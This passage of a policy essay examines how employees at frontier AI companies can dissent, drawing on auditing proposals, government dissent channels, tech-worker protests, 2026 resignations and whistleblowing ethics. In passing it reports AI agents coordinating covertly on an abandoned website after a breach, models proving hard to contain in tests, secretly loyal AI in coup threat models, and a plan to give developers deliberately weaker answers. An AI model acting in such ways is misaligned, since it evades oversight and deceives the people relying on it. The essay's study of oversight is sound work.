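The 2023 directors made their position worse by explaining so little. The board gave staff one vague sentence about candour, and staff faced an obvious threat to their jobs and savings. A committee that halted a single model and showed employees the test results would be asking much less of them. So 2023 is an imperfect guide to what would happen if Kolter's committee used its veto, but the committee would be unwise to use it without support among the people who build the models. At Anthropic, if Mowshowitz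 is right about the employees' shares, staff and founders could use a vote to do what OpenAI's staff did by threatening to resign.

### Outside auditors

Most of what a board knows about a company comes from management. Auditors could give it a second source, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out in detail how this might work. It proposes that independent experts use non-public information to check AI companies' safety and security claims. Audits would cover the products a company sells, how it uses models internally, and how it makes safety decisions.

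The proposal has four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which it describes as the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can mainly draw conclusions about the properties of a particular system. The proposal recommends this level for frontier AI generally. It recommends that the leading companies soon move to the next level, where auditors have more access to private information and rely less on the company's word. At the top level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to do that.

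Brundage works for AVERI, an organisation that promotes this kind of auditing, and some of the other authors work for METR and Apollo Research, which already test AI companies' models. They would benefit if the proposal succeeded, but they also know from experience what companies refuse to show.

In practice, outside oversight can fall far short, as it did in the investigation of July's Hugging Face breach. Blumenthal's letter cites a New York Times report that OpenAI dictated the terms on which METR and Redwood Research examined the breach.

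| | What the proposal asks for | What the investigators got |
|---|---|---|
| **Scope** | Auditors choose their methods and can adjust the scope as problems emerge | OpenAI reportedly set the terms |
| **Period** | Continuous monitoring, with extra reviews after serious incidents | Data on one week of the models' activity |
| **Access** | Model internals, training processes, governance records and staff interviews | Six days with internal records, and limits on other access |
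| **Results** | A full report for the board and a summary or redacted version for outsiders | METR published a detailed report |

The one-week limit mattered because investigators who can see only one week cannot tell a board how long a problem lasted. Other researchers later found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website, where AI agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's had been communicating for weeks. Blumenthal asked whether OpenAI had refused the investigators anything they requested and whether it had given them data about the site. OpenAI may have had good security reasons for some of its limits, and six days of access was much better than none.

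This arrangement was voluntary, as most access is. Brundage and colleagues describe individually negotiated contracts that let the company influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and what the assessors publish. The public rarely sees the terms. They propose standard terms of engagement to stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor, and a nonprofit body to oversee the auditors. They also want to explore ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they examine.

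Auditors can make it harder for a chief executive to tell the board that everything is fine, and they could give dissenting employees a legitimate outsider to talk to, though they cannot stop a release themselves. If a contract gives auditors the right to interview staff, an engineer who answers their questions has the company's permission to do so. Such a contract would have made the dispute over OpenAI's October dismissals easier to resolve. The proposal also recommends legal safe harbours for good-faith auditing, which would help employees only if they protected the people who answer an auditor's questions as well as the auditor.

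## What can AI companies learn from dissent procedures in other institutions?

On the evening of January 27, 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning. They feared that cold weather would stiffen the rubber O-rings sealing the boosters' joints. NASA managers challenged the advice, and Thiokol's managers then overruled their engineers and approved the launch. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board. A presidential commission later found that the NASA officials who gave final approval had not known about the engineers' objections.

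A dissent procedure can ensure that whoever makes the final decision has heard an engineer's advice, but it can't make managers take that advice. *Stifling Dissent*, a comparison of US agencies by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, distinguishes channels that only tell leaders about a disagreement from channels that also investigate who is right. The channels that investigate exist mostly in agencies whose disputes are technical.

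| Procedure | Who may use it | Who answers | Time allowed | Is the objection published? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **US nuclear regulator: non-concurrence** | Staff who write, review or approve a draft | A senior manager above the person signing it | Target of 11–15 working days | If the employee asks and management agrees |
| **US nuclear regulator: differing professional opinion** | Staff and contractors | The head of the office concerned, after a panel review | Target of 11–21 working days | If the employee asks and management agrees |
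| **State Department: Dissent Channel** | Employees who are US citizens | The Secretary of State's policy planning staff | 2 working days to acknowledge, normally 30–60 to reply | No |
| **NASA: Formal Dissent** | Members of a project team | The next level of management, and so on up to the head of NASA | No fixed limit | Not routinely, but it goes in the project's records |
| **British civil service: written direction** | The top official in a department | The minister | No fixed limit, but the spending waits | Usually |

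### The nuclear regulator

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects American nuclear plants. Its staff can object to a draft through "non-concurrence", and to a position the agency has already adopted through a "differing professional opinion".

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *NRC Non-Concurrence Process* (2020) usually requires an employee who disagrees with a document to try informal discussion first. The employee then fills in a form giving their reasons and an alternative, and their supervisor adds comments. If the employee wants a written answer, a coordinator agrees on a summary of the dispute with them and then writes an evaluation. Agreeing on the summary first makes it harder for the coordinator to answer an objection the employee never made. The form goes to everyone who has to approve the document, and those who have already approved it can change their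 minds.

The official responsible for the document normally can't sign it until this is finished. Managers must not blame the employee for the delay. In return, the employee must do any work that follows from the final decision, even if they dislike it.

A differing professional opinion gets a more independent review. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *NRC Differing Professional Opinion Program* (2023) provides for a panel, normally of three people. One comes from a list the employee can supply, and none should have authority over the employee. The panel must ignore the employee's qualifications and possible motives. The office head makes the decision and isn't bound by the panel's report, but employees can appeal to the agency's executive director or, in some cases, to the commissioners.

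Staff use the two processes about ten times a year or less, according to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026). Non-concurrences used to take 59 working days, and differing opinions often took longer than the agency's target of 135. In March 2026 the agency cut its targets to those in the table. Its first two trials of the faster non-concurrence process averaged 7.5 days.

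The agency saved time by checking whether it had already answered the same objection, freeing reviewers from their other work, and ranking each case by its importance to safety. Congress had asked for something like this ranking, and so had former commissioners and staff at a workshop described in the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Report on Improving NRC Organizational Culture* (2025). Ranking cases is a sensible way to allocate reviewers' time, but the disagreement is often about how dangerous something is, and an employee who loses that argument at the ranking stage will get a less thorough review. Two trials are also too few to show that the faster process can handle a hard case.

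It is harder to find out whether the objections change anything. The Project On Government Oversight found few public success stories for dissent channels across the government. Fear of reprisal has also been a persistent worry, so the NRC commissioned a study of it, completed in 2018, and revised both sets of rules partly in response. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's earlier *Audit of NRC's Non-Concurrence Process* recommended that managers decide what they expected of the process and tell staff.

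### The State Department

The State Department's Dissent Channel grew out of anger among American diplomats over the Vietnam War. It covers disagreements about foreign policy, while complaints about fraud or lawbreaking go to the inspector general. The department's *Dissent Channel* (1998) lets diplomats send messages without a supervisor's approval. An ambassador who is given a dissent message must transmit it promptly, even if the ambassador thinks it is wrong. Copies go to the Secretary of State and a few other senior officials, and the policy planning staff drafts a reply.

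The rules give dissenters strong protection on paper. Performance reviews may not mention use of the channel negatively, and anyone who retaliates or reveals an author's name can face discipline, up to dismissal.

*The State Department Dissent Channel* (Berndt and Holzer, 2023) reports that the department's archives hold 404 dissent messages. Diplomats sent almost nine a year between 1972 and 2017. *The U.S. Department of State's "Dissent Channel"* (Congressional Research Service, 2017) looked at the few that had become public and concluded that such messages may rarely affect policy. It found one exception, a 1992 message about Bosnia that some people credit with helping to bring about the 1995 peace agreement.

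Berndt and Holzer think the channel does more than this, and write that messages have prompted policy reviews, shifted timetables and influenced how leaders thought about the same problem years later. Holzer used to oversee the channel, so she has seen evidence that outsiders haven't, but she also has a reason to think well of it. Secrecy makes the disagreement nearly impossible to settle, because a message that changed a minor policy would probably stay classified, while the ones that leak tend to be about decisions a president had already committed to.

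In 1971 Archer Blood, the US consul general in what is now Bangladesh, sent an early and famous dissent accusing Pakistan's army of "selective genocide". The Nixon administration had him reassigned to Washington. During the Reagan administration, the Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Dissent in the Foreign Service* reported that many officers said they were afraid to use the dissent channel, and that officers had sent only five messages through it in the previous year.

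More recent evidence is not encouraging either, and it suggests that leaders can make a channel much less useful without abolishing it. In March 2025 a group of officers used the channel to oppose the dismantling of USAID, the US foreign aid agency. One of them told The Foreign Service Journal (2026) that the Secretary of State had publicly denied that their message existed. The department has since begun rating diplomats on "fidelity". The American Foreign Service Association, the diplomats' union, surveyed only its own members for *At the Breaking Point* (2025), and 77% of respondents called the fidelity rating a major or moderate concern. New staff no longer hear about the channel during orientation, according to a New York Times report summarised in AlterNet's *US diplomatic capacity is being 'decimated from within' as morale plummets*.

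### NASA

In 2003, 17 years after Challenger, the shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth and killed seven astronauts. Foam had damaged its wing during launch. Engineers wanted images of the wing while the shuttle was in orbit, but managers did not try to get them. Michael Roberto, who studied the accident with two colleagues, argues that NASA's culture made it hard for technical experts to dissent or share bad news (Roberto (2026), in *NASA Issues Investigative Report About Starliner Failure*).

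NASA's later reforms gave dissenters a formal process. Officials called technical authorities, who cover engineering, safety and health, now guide each dissent through it, according to NASA's *Formal Dissent and Technical Authority* (2023). Their line of authority is separate from that of the managers who run a project's budget and schedule.

NASA's procedural requirements give a team member three choices: agree with a decision, disagree but fully support it, or dissent. If the member dissents, the two sides write a joint account of the facts they agree on, their positions and their recommendations, then send it to the next level of management and notify the level above that. In an emergency, they can present the case orally to everyone affected and write it up afterwards. A dissenter who is still unhappy can keep appealing, up to the head of the agency (NASA's *Dissenting Opinion Process*).

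The joint account is especially useful because two people who have to agree on the facts may discover that they don't disagree. NASA's *Dissenting Opinion FAQs* point out that if they still disagree, the manager above them can decide faster because the issue is already clearly laid out.

There seem to be no public figures on how often staff use NASA's formal dissent process or how often they win. Other evidence suggests that the process has not fixed the agency's culture, even after more than 15 years. In February 2026 NASA published a report on the troubled 2024 test flight of Boeing's Starliner spacecraft, which carried two astronauts. Jared Isaacman, who heads NASA, said the most troubling failure was "decision-making and leadership", not hardware, Scientific American reported. He also told staff that advocacy for the programme had "exceeded reasonable bounds" and created a culture of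 mistrust, according to The Space Review. Roberto saw many of the same problems he had found after the Columbia disaster.

### The British written direction

British departments have a procedure that works quite differently, because it makes the person who overrules an objection sign for it.

Each UK government department has an accounting officer, normally its most senior civil servant, who answers personally to Parliament for how the department spends public money. The Treasury's handbook, *Managing Public Money*, sets four tests for any spending proposal: it must have legal authority, meet Parliament's standards of conduct, offer value for money and be feasible. If a minister wants to go ahead with a proposal that fails a test, the accounting officer must say so and ask for a written direction. Once the minister gives one, the official carries out the decision and the minister takes responsibility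 for it.

The official then sends the papers to the Treasury and to the head of the National Audit Office, who normally passes them to a committee of Parliament. The department publishes them unless there is a good public-interest reason to wait.

In 1991 Tim Lankester, the top official at Britain's aid ministry, objected to paying for the Pergau dam in Malaysia because it was bad value. The foreign secretary directed him to pay. The High Court ruled the aid unlawful in 1994. In 2015 ministers overruled an official to give £3 million to the charity Kids Company, which closed within weeks. In 2022 the Home Office's top official said there was too little evidence that sending asylum seekers to Rwanda would deter others. The home secretary directed him to proceed, and a new government scrapped the scheme in 2024.

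These cases are famous because they went badly, so they don't show that officials are usually right. Ministers gave an unusual number of directions in 2020, many of them for pandemic support that nobody had time to assess properly, and it isn't obvious that waiting would have been better. If a minister drops a bad idea because an official threatens to ask for a direction, no direction is given, so published directions don't show how often the procedure works.

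The procedure is also narrow. A junior official can't use it, and an accounting officer can't use it merely because a policy is unwise.

### What transfers to an AI company

The first difficulty is that most of these procedures are too slow for urgent decisions. In June, by one account, Anthropic had 90 minutes to take down two models. The NRC's process would take longer than that even if it met its new targets, and the State Department might not reply to a dissent until after the next model had been released. The exceptions are NASA's emergency hearing and the British direction, which can take a day or less because neither requires anyone to settle who is right before acting.

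A slower review could still be useful after a release, because many AI disputes recur with each model. If a panel took three weeks to decide whether a type of test was adequate, its decision would be too late for one release but in time for the next. An AI company could therefore copy both of the NRC's processes, letting employees object quickly before a release and having a panel review the general question later. OpenAI's present policy has neither an independent panel nor an appeal.

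Secrecy need not prevent AI companies from publishing staff objections. The NRC handles classified reactor information and still publishes some objections with parts removed. A company could send the full objection to its board at once and publish a redacted version months later, when the technical details matter less to rivals. Legal liability may be a harder problem. If a model hurts people, a senior researcher's written warning would be strong evidence for plaintiffs, so the company's lawyers may prefer that staff raise such objections orally rather than in writing.

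The most serious gap is that nobody outside the company has the power to follow up. A British minister hesitates to sign the letter partly because auditors and Parliament will read it. A chief executive risks very little by signing a letter that nobody else will see. A safety committee or trust could read it, but a board may want the same launch as the chief executive.

California's SB 53 offers a partial solution. If a large developer wrote a direction procedure into its published safety framework, ignoring the procedure would break the law, and any employee could report the violation. The company could remove the procedure later, but it would have to do so in public.

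### A written direction for a government request

No company is known to use such a procedure, but it could work like this:

1. The company names a senior safety officer, whom the chief executive cannot dismiss without the board's consent, and gives that person a few published tests. A decision might have to be lawful, follow the safety framework and rest on enough evidence about the harm from both releasing and withholding the model.
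2. When a government asks for something, the company asks the official to put it in writing, including who is asking, what they want and whether any law requires it. If the official refuses, the company records the refusal.
3. Any employee who works on the model can send the safety officer a short objection. If the officer thinks the decision fails a test, the officer writes a page explaining why.
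4. The chief executive either changes the decision or signs a direction to go ahead, with reasons.
5. Both documents go to the board and an outside auditor within a day, and the company publishes what it can after a fixed period.

In the earlier example, the White House asks a company to release a model six weeks early. The safety officer would object that the company hadn't finished its tests. The chief executive could still release the model, but could not later tell staff that the government had left no choice, because the file would show a request with no legal penalty attached. Officials would also have to take responsibility for the request by signing it, and some would probably drop a casual request instead.

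The procedure has to record objections to withholding as well as objections to releases. A written request on the morning of June 12 would have settled much of the dispute over what officials asked Anthropic to do and what it refused. An employee who feared that hospitals would lose a tool for finding security flaws could then have objected under the test about withholding. The chief executive would still have had to comply with the letter that evening, because it was a binding order, but the company would have had a dated record of the harm to show a court or the Commerce Department.

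A signed direction from the chief executive would leave several problems unsolved. It cannot make an illegal act legal, so it would not protect an engineer who knowingly broke an export control. If officials classified their request, the company could show it to only a few people. A confident executive, or one under enough pressure, will sign anyway. The safety officer could also become too friendly with management, or object so often that nobody reads the objections.

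A signature also doesn't settle the moral question. It suits officials who accept that someone else has the right to decide and who want an honest record. An engineer who believes that a model will kill people may feel no less responsible after the chief executive agrees to take the blame, and some colleagues may find it too easy to stop worrying once someone else has accepted responsibility.

Existing proposals include several parts of a dissent procedure. The written finding proposed by the Atlantic Council would record the government's reasons, but only when it restricts a model. The auditors proposed by Brundage and colleagues could read the company's documents, and staff could raise objections outside the company through the channel requested in the 2024 "Right to Warn" letter. None of the three proposals would require an executive who overrules a safety objection to sign for that decision.

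## Do protest and resignation change decisions?

None of the procedures used elsewhere can force an executive to change a decision. Employees who have objected and lost can still make the decision harder to carry out by protesting, refusing the work or leaving. This sometimes succeeds. The best-documented success is Google's withdrawal from a Pentagon drone project in 2018, but by the end of 2022 Google had won a share of a large Pentagon cloud contract.

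### Where leverage comes from

The most obvious source of leverage is that few people can do the work. In 2024 Google made a deal, reportedly worth $2.7 billion, that brought back Noam Shazeer and another AI researcher it had lost. Fortune (2026) reported that by June 2026 Shazeer was leaving again. Scarce researchers don't always use their leverage in favour of caution. Before leaving the first time, Shazeer apparently wrote an anonymous memo complaining that Google was too slow and too risk-averse.

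A departure can also slow down the people who stay. *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2010) studied the collaborators of 112 eminent life scientists who died while still active. The collaborators' quality-adjusted output fell by 5 to 8% and stayed down. A frontier AI company may recover faster, because it has many more people working on the same problem than a university laboratory does.

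Bad publicity can put off potential recruits. In 2019, former Facebook recruiters told CNBC that the share of new graduates from top universities who accepted the company's job offers had dropped from about 85% to between 35% and 55%. The reported drop followed the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy misused Facebook users' data. Facebook said the figures were wrong.

Employees also have credibility with the public because they have seen how the company works. They keep this leverage even if the company can replace them the next day.

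Employees have little leverage when a rival company or a colleague will do the work instead. When Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology surveyed American AI professionals in 2020, most felt neutral or positive about working on Pentagon projects. Secrecy also weakens employees' leverage, since people cannot support a protest they have not heard about. If the government has issued a binding order, management may not be able to make any concessions lawfully.

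### Four cases from before 2026

| | What staff wanted | What happened | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Yahoo, 2015** | The security chief reportedly objected to secret scanning of customers' email | He left, and the scanning had reportedly stopped by late 2016 | Nobody has shown that his departure ended it |
| **Apple, 2016** | Engineers did not want to help the FBI unlock an iPhone | Apple refused, and the FBI dropped the case | Management had already refused, and the FBI found another way in |
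| **Google, Project Maven, 2018** | Cancel a drone contract and never build "warfare technology" | Google let the contract expire and ruled out AI weapons | The contract was small and the publicity was bad |
| **Google, Project Nimbus, 2024** | Drop a cloud contract with Israel | Google kept the contract and dismissed about 50 people | Google blamed the protesters' conduct, not their opinions |

In February 2016 a federal magistrate ordered Apple to write software to help the FBI guess the passcode of an iPhone used by one of the attackers who had killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, refused publicly and fought the order in court. The New York Times then interviewed more than half a dozen current and former Apple employees, some of whom said engineers might refuse the work or resign if Apple lost.

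Apple had told the court that the job would take six to ten people two to four weeks, so a few refusals could have caused a serious delay. Nobody had to carry out the threat, because the FBI paid an outsider for a way into the phone. The engineers also agreed with their management, so the case doesn't show what they could have done if Cook had wanted to comply.

Reuters reported in October 2016 that Yahoo had complied with US intelligence officials by secretly searching all its customers' incoming email for information the officials had specified. According to former employees, chief executive Marissa Mayer and Yahoo's top lawyer had the email engineers write the program without telling the security team. The security team found it within weeks and at first thought hackers had planted it.

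Alex Stamos, who ran that team, left for Facebook in June 2015. Former employees told Reuters that he left because of the scanning, but he did not say so at the time, and the public learned of the scanning 16 months later. Yahoo called the report misleading and said that no such scanning existed on its systems. The New York Times reported that a secret court order had required the search, which had since stopped. Stamos had little leverage because other engineers had already written the program and outsiders did not know about it.

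Google's staff had much more leverage over Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon. In 2018 roughly 4,000 employees signed a petition and several resigned, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. In June, Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that the company would not renew the contract. According to Gizmodo, she said Google would not choose to pursue it now because the backlash had been so damaging, which is unusually direct evidence from an executive that a protest worked.

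The signers got less than they asked for. Google kept working on the project until the contract ran out in 2019. Its new AI principles ruled out weapons and some kinds of surveillance, but explicitly allowed other military work. The contract was also cheap to give up, at a reported $9 million, though some managers expected it to grow much larger. The Pentagon continued the project with other suppliers.

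Google dropped the ban on weapons and surveillance from its principles in February 2025. In April 2026 its staff petitioned against a classified agreement with the Pentagon, which Google then signed. The Pentagon named eight companies in such agreements on May 1, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026). With that many suppliers, one company's refusal would have made little difference to the Pentagon.

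Project Nimbus is a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon provide cloud computing to the Israeli government. In April 2024 employees protesting against the contract occupied Google offices in New York and California, including the office of the head of Google's cloud business, and police arrested nine of them. Google dismissed 28 people the next day and, by the organisers' count, about 50 in all. The organisers said some of those dismissed had not taken part, but Google said it had confirmed that all of them were involved in disruptive activity.

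The Nimbus protest involved fewer people than the Maven protest, and the contract was much larger. The occupation also gave Google a reason other than employees' views to dismiss them. Google had cut 12,000 jobs the year before, so its staff had more reason to worry about finding another job. Any of these differences could explain why the Nimbus protest failed.

### Why the famous cases mislead

People who write about employee protest nearly always mention Maven, and few mention petitions that management ignored, which makes protest look more effective than it probably is. Employees also tend to organise where they expect management to listen. Briscoe, Chin and Hambrick (2014) found that gay and lesbian employee groups at large American companies were more likely to form under politically liberal chief executives. If the same is true at AI companies, the protests that occur are the ones with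 the best chances, and their success rate would overstate the chances of staff at a company with less sympathetic leaders.

Some successes also go unseen. A manager who drops a plan after a few engineers object in private will not announce it, so nobody knows whether the true success rate is higher or lower than the known cases suggest.

Most research on the question doesn't solve this problem. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) surveyed six years of activism and attributed its successes to a shared culture and high demand for scarce talent, but considered its prospects uncertain. That explanation fits Maven, but testing it would require a list of every campaign, including the failures, and a record of what each company did several years later. The later record matters because the Maven protest, which looked like a clear victory in June 2018, now looks like a temporary one.

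### The departures of 2026

Many of the people who resigned in 2026 wanted to warn the public about the whole industry, so it is harder to say whether they succeeded. In February Mrinank Sharma, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, published a two-page letter with footnotes about "interconnected crises" and the pressure to "set aside what matters most", and said he planned to study poetry. His letter gave Anthropic little to concede. The same week, Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over a specific decision, to put advertisements in ChatGPT. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* expressed doubt that employees who made vague warnings and then disappeared would slow anything down.

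Alex Turner, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, had a more specific aim. He wanted to stop Google's classified deal with the Pentagon. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind* (2026), he describes lobbying Jeff Dean over lunch and then messaging Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind. According to *‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’* (Stan, 2026), Turner sent Hassabis 25 pages of proposed contract terms and oversight measures, and Google signed the deal while senior policy staff were still reviewing them. Turner thinks he may have made the Pentagon more hesitant, but says senior managers had insisted Google would not sign and largely ignored his warnings.

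Turner also had a moral argument to use on Dean and Hassabis. He pointed out that both men, and DeepMind itself, had pledged in 2018 not to take part in developing lethal autonomous weapons. Dean left Google in August 2026, though Turner acknowledged that no public information linked his departure to the deal.

Others also left Google over its military work. A director left in June, saying that management had "lost its moral compass" (Collins, 2026, *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass’*). Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind research engineer, resigned in October (Biddle, 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*). She had earlier complained that managers responded to workers' concerns by asking them to trust the leadership. There is no public sign that any of these departures changed the contract.

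Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September got far more attention. Coxon had spent three years working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, at OpenAI and then Anthropic. *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reproduced his statement, in which he wrote, "Neither company is acting responsibly." He thought that American companies could agree to slow down, but that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable.

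The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) reported that the post had more than 100 million views within days, and that three senators who had disagreed about AI came to support the same bill. ABC News' *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026) reported that within days, Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk had all said AI development needed to slow down.

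The pressure had been building for months before Coxon's announcement, so Coxon cannot be credited with all of this. In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies had signed a letter calling for tools to deliberately slow the pace of automated AI development. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that OpenAI and Anthropic had already taken steps to pause training while they investigated incidents such as the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had publicly supported slowing down the day before Coxon's announcement. However, agreeing to slow down did not mean that the companies had done so. On August 28, OpenAI had begun training a model significantly more powerful than Astra.

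Coxon's testimony to the New York City Council on October 5 had a smaller but clearer result. Companies also sent staff to the hearing, where OpenAI's Morgan Dwyer said that no level of catastrophic risk was remotely acceptable and that OpenAI should not train models unless it could make "an extremely strong case" that humans could control them. Employees can now quote these statements to their managers. The council was considering ten AI bills, and one proposal would give whistleblowers part of the fines that companies pay.

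Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly supported Coxon without leaving the company. "Jacob is correct here," he wrote, putting the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. His colleague Samuel Marks, writing in a personal capacity, said that more senior employees were more worried.

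Hubinger made Coxon's warning much harder to dismiss, because a company can call a former employee bitter or badly informed but can't easily say that about the person it still employs to lead the research. Coxon had given Hubinger the occasion to speak. At least in this case, one person leaving and another staying worked better together than either would have alone.

The warnings continued through the autumn. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had quit by early October and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary. The people who warned Mills in November said unreleased models had become difficult, if not impossible, to contain in internal tests, and several employees thought executives no longer understood how serious the risks were.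 Unlike Coxon and Hubinger, they stayed anonymous, so outsiders could not judge how much they knew.

### Should safety-minded staff leave?

In an open letter, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Yoshua Bengio (2026), whose research helped create modern AI, argued that safety teams are not slowing the race enough, because their work sometimes conflicts with the goal of shipping the next model. He admitted that he had once believed what he needed to believe to keep doing work he loved. He wanted researchers to move to organisations such as LawZero, the nonprofit he founded to build safe AI, which had just received commitments of more than $200 million from Canada and Germany. He was therefore recruiting as well as giving moral advice, though that doesn't make the advice wrong.

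Bengio conceded that people inside the companies have far more information and resources than the public, which is the main argument against his view. Joe Carlsmith did the opposite of what Bengio recommends. *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025) describes his decision to leave a charitable funder to help design Claude's character, a job he could hardly do anywhere else.

Many people who stay also expect someone worse to replace them if they leave. Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team in August, wrote that his former colleagues believe "less conscientious people take their place" if they stop, but that they may take part in enormous harm if they continue (Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*). Benton chose METR, the outside evaluator, because he thinks the public will not support restraint unless it can see what the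 companies are doing.

The replacement argument is weaker when many people leave at once or when nobody fills the post. A company can replace one researcher fairly easily, but not a hundred in a month, as OpenAI's board learned in November 2023 when nearly all the staff threatened to go. When Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, the company broke up the team they had led, which studied how to control superhuman AI. If nobody replaces a safety researcher, resigning doesn't put a reckless person in the job, but the company may still do less safety work.

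Access matters only if someone uses it, and the researchers whose concerns led OpenAI to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra had to be at the company to raise them. However, a less worried team might have reported the same test results, and a company that holds back one model can still be training the next.

People who leave have also had successes, as when OpenAI backed down over its non-disparagement agreements in 2024. Former employee Daniel Kokotajlo objected to a specific practice that OpenAI could drop without giving up much. A company would have to give up far more to slow AI development.

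The companies hold most of the better evidence. They know who replaced each person who left, how long that took and whether the next release had weaker tests. They may also know which objections changed a decision and who made them. The evidence would support staying if teams that lost their most worried members approved more releases with unfinished tests than similar teams elsewhere. Bengio's case would be much stronger if insiders' objections almost never changed anything. Comparing job acceptance rates before and after a public resignation would show whether quitting makes recruitment harder.

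Even with those records, researchers would be comparing a handful of companies that change their rules every few months. The evidence so far doesn't support a general rule for either staying or leaving. It supports staying more strongly for employees whose objections have visibly changed a release, and leaving more strongly for those who mainly make models more powerful, because their work adds to the danger they are worried about.

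### Does automation weaken staff?

A threat to stop work is effective only if the company needs the work. According to Stan, Coxon told the council that AI now writes most of the code at AI companies and that staff no longer check it very carefully.

*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that even dictators need soldiers to fight and civil servants to run the government, and that these people can limit what a leader does by refusing. In the worst case, AI systems could become better than the best human experts at strategy, weapons development and hacking, and a small group could then do without these people. The paper lists the leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials among those most likely to attempt a coup. AI systems could also be loyal to one person, perhaps without anyone else knowing.

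A dispute over a release is far less serious than a coup, but the same reasoning applies. In 2016, Apple thought it would need six to ten people to write the software the FBI wanted. If AI agents could write it, a chief executive who wanted to comply might need only one willing engineer. The others could still refuse on grounds of conscience, but their refusal would not delay the work.

The best reply is that refusing to work is only part of what gives staff influence. Coxon was replaceable, but his warning mattered because people believed he knew what he was talking about. A company will have employees who can give credible warnings as long as it has employees who understand its models. Those who remain may even be harder to replace, because each will supervise more of the work.

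Companies could also train the models themselves to refuse. Davidson and colleagues want developers to set rules against helping with coups and to audit models for hidden loyalties. These measures could stop an outsider or a rogue executive, but they are a poor substitute for employees who can disagree with the company, because the company decides what its models refuse.

The reply is weaker when fewer people are involved. If only 20 people understand a company's best model, rather than 2,000, there are fewer potential witnesses, and the company can more easily select loyal ones and work out who talked. Staff are therefore likely to lose the power to delay a project before they lose the power to expose it. Nobody has measured how much of either power they have lost.

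Employees who expect their bargaining power to shrink have a reason to use it now on lasting protections, such as outside audits with a right to interview staff, instead of on a single contract. Those protections would need to be ones that management can't withdraw on its own. Google's staff won a published ban on AI weapons in 2018, but the company deleted it less than seven years later.

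## How should an employee decide what to do?

An employee who knows the legal risks and the odds of success still has to decide whether dissent is right and what form it should take. Three philosophers have given influential answers. Richard De George wrote about a car that caught fire, Michael Davis about the Challenger disaster, and Candice Delmas about leaked state secrets, so their answers need some adapting to fit an AI company.

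### Preventing harm or avoiding complicity

De George was writing in 1981 about the Ford Pinto, whose fuel tank could rupture when another car hit it from behind. Lee, in *DeGeorge's Conditions*, quotes his rule of thumb, which permits engineers and other workers to go public about an unsafe product on three conditions:

1. The product will do serious and considerable harm.
2. They have told their superiors.
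3. If their immediate superiors did nothing, they have tried every channel inside the company, including the board.

He thought they had a duty to go public only if they met two more:

4. They have documents that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer that they are right and the company is wrong.
5. They have strong evidence that going public will prevent the harm.

These conditions don't require anyone to have broken a law, so a lawful release that might kill people can qualify. A mistaken withdrawal fits less well, because a product that nobody can use doesn't harm anyone directly. The Ethics Centre's *Corporate whistleblowing* sets out a later version of De George's conditions, which includes harm that a firm does through its "product or policy". Cutting hospitals off from a security tool could count as a policy.

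Under these conditions, an AI employee will often be permitted to speak out but not obliged to. People who argue about a release usually have the same test results but interpret them differently, so the documents may not convince an impartial observer. Going public may also not prevent much harm if a rival is about to release a similar model.

In *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing*, Davis (1996) argued that theories like De George's don't fit real whistleblowers, who often suffer badly for speaking out and prevent nothing. His test case was Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who testified to the presidential commission on the Challenger disaster, after the astronauts had died. De George could reply that the testimony might prevent another accident, but Boisjoly could hardly have had strong evidence beforehand that it would.

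*Whistleblowing*, published by Oxford University Press, quotes Davis as writing that the duty to speak should "derive from complicity in wrongdoing rather than from the ability to prevent harm". In 2003 Davis wrote that the duty falls on an employee who believes that the firm is doing something seriously wrong and that their own work will contribute to it unless they reveal what they know.

Suppose a safety researcher and an accountant both learn that their company is about to release a dangerous model. If they have equally good evidence, De George's conditions apply equally to both. On Davis's account, the researcher, whose report will help justify the release, has a duty to speak, and the accountant may have none.

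The two accounts also differ when a company weighs a danger carefully, breaks no law and decides in good faith to take the risk. De George's account requires only the prospect of serious harm. Davis's requires serious wrongdoing, and a risk taken in good faith may be a mistake but not wrongdoing. When Anthropic planned to give AI developers deliberately weaker answers without telling them, nobody was likely to get hurt, so De George's conditions would not apply. But Davis's might bind an engineer who built the feature and thought the deception seriously wrong.

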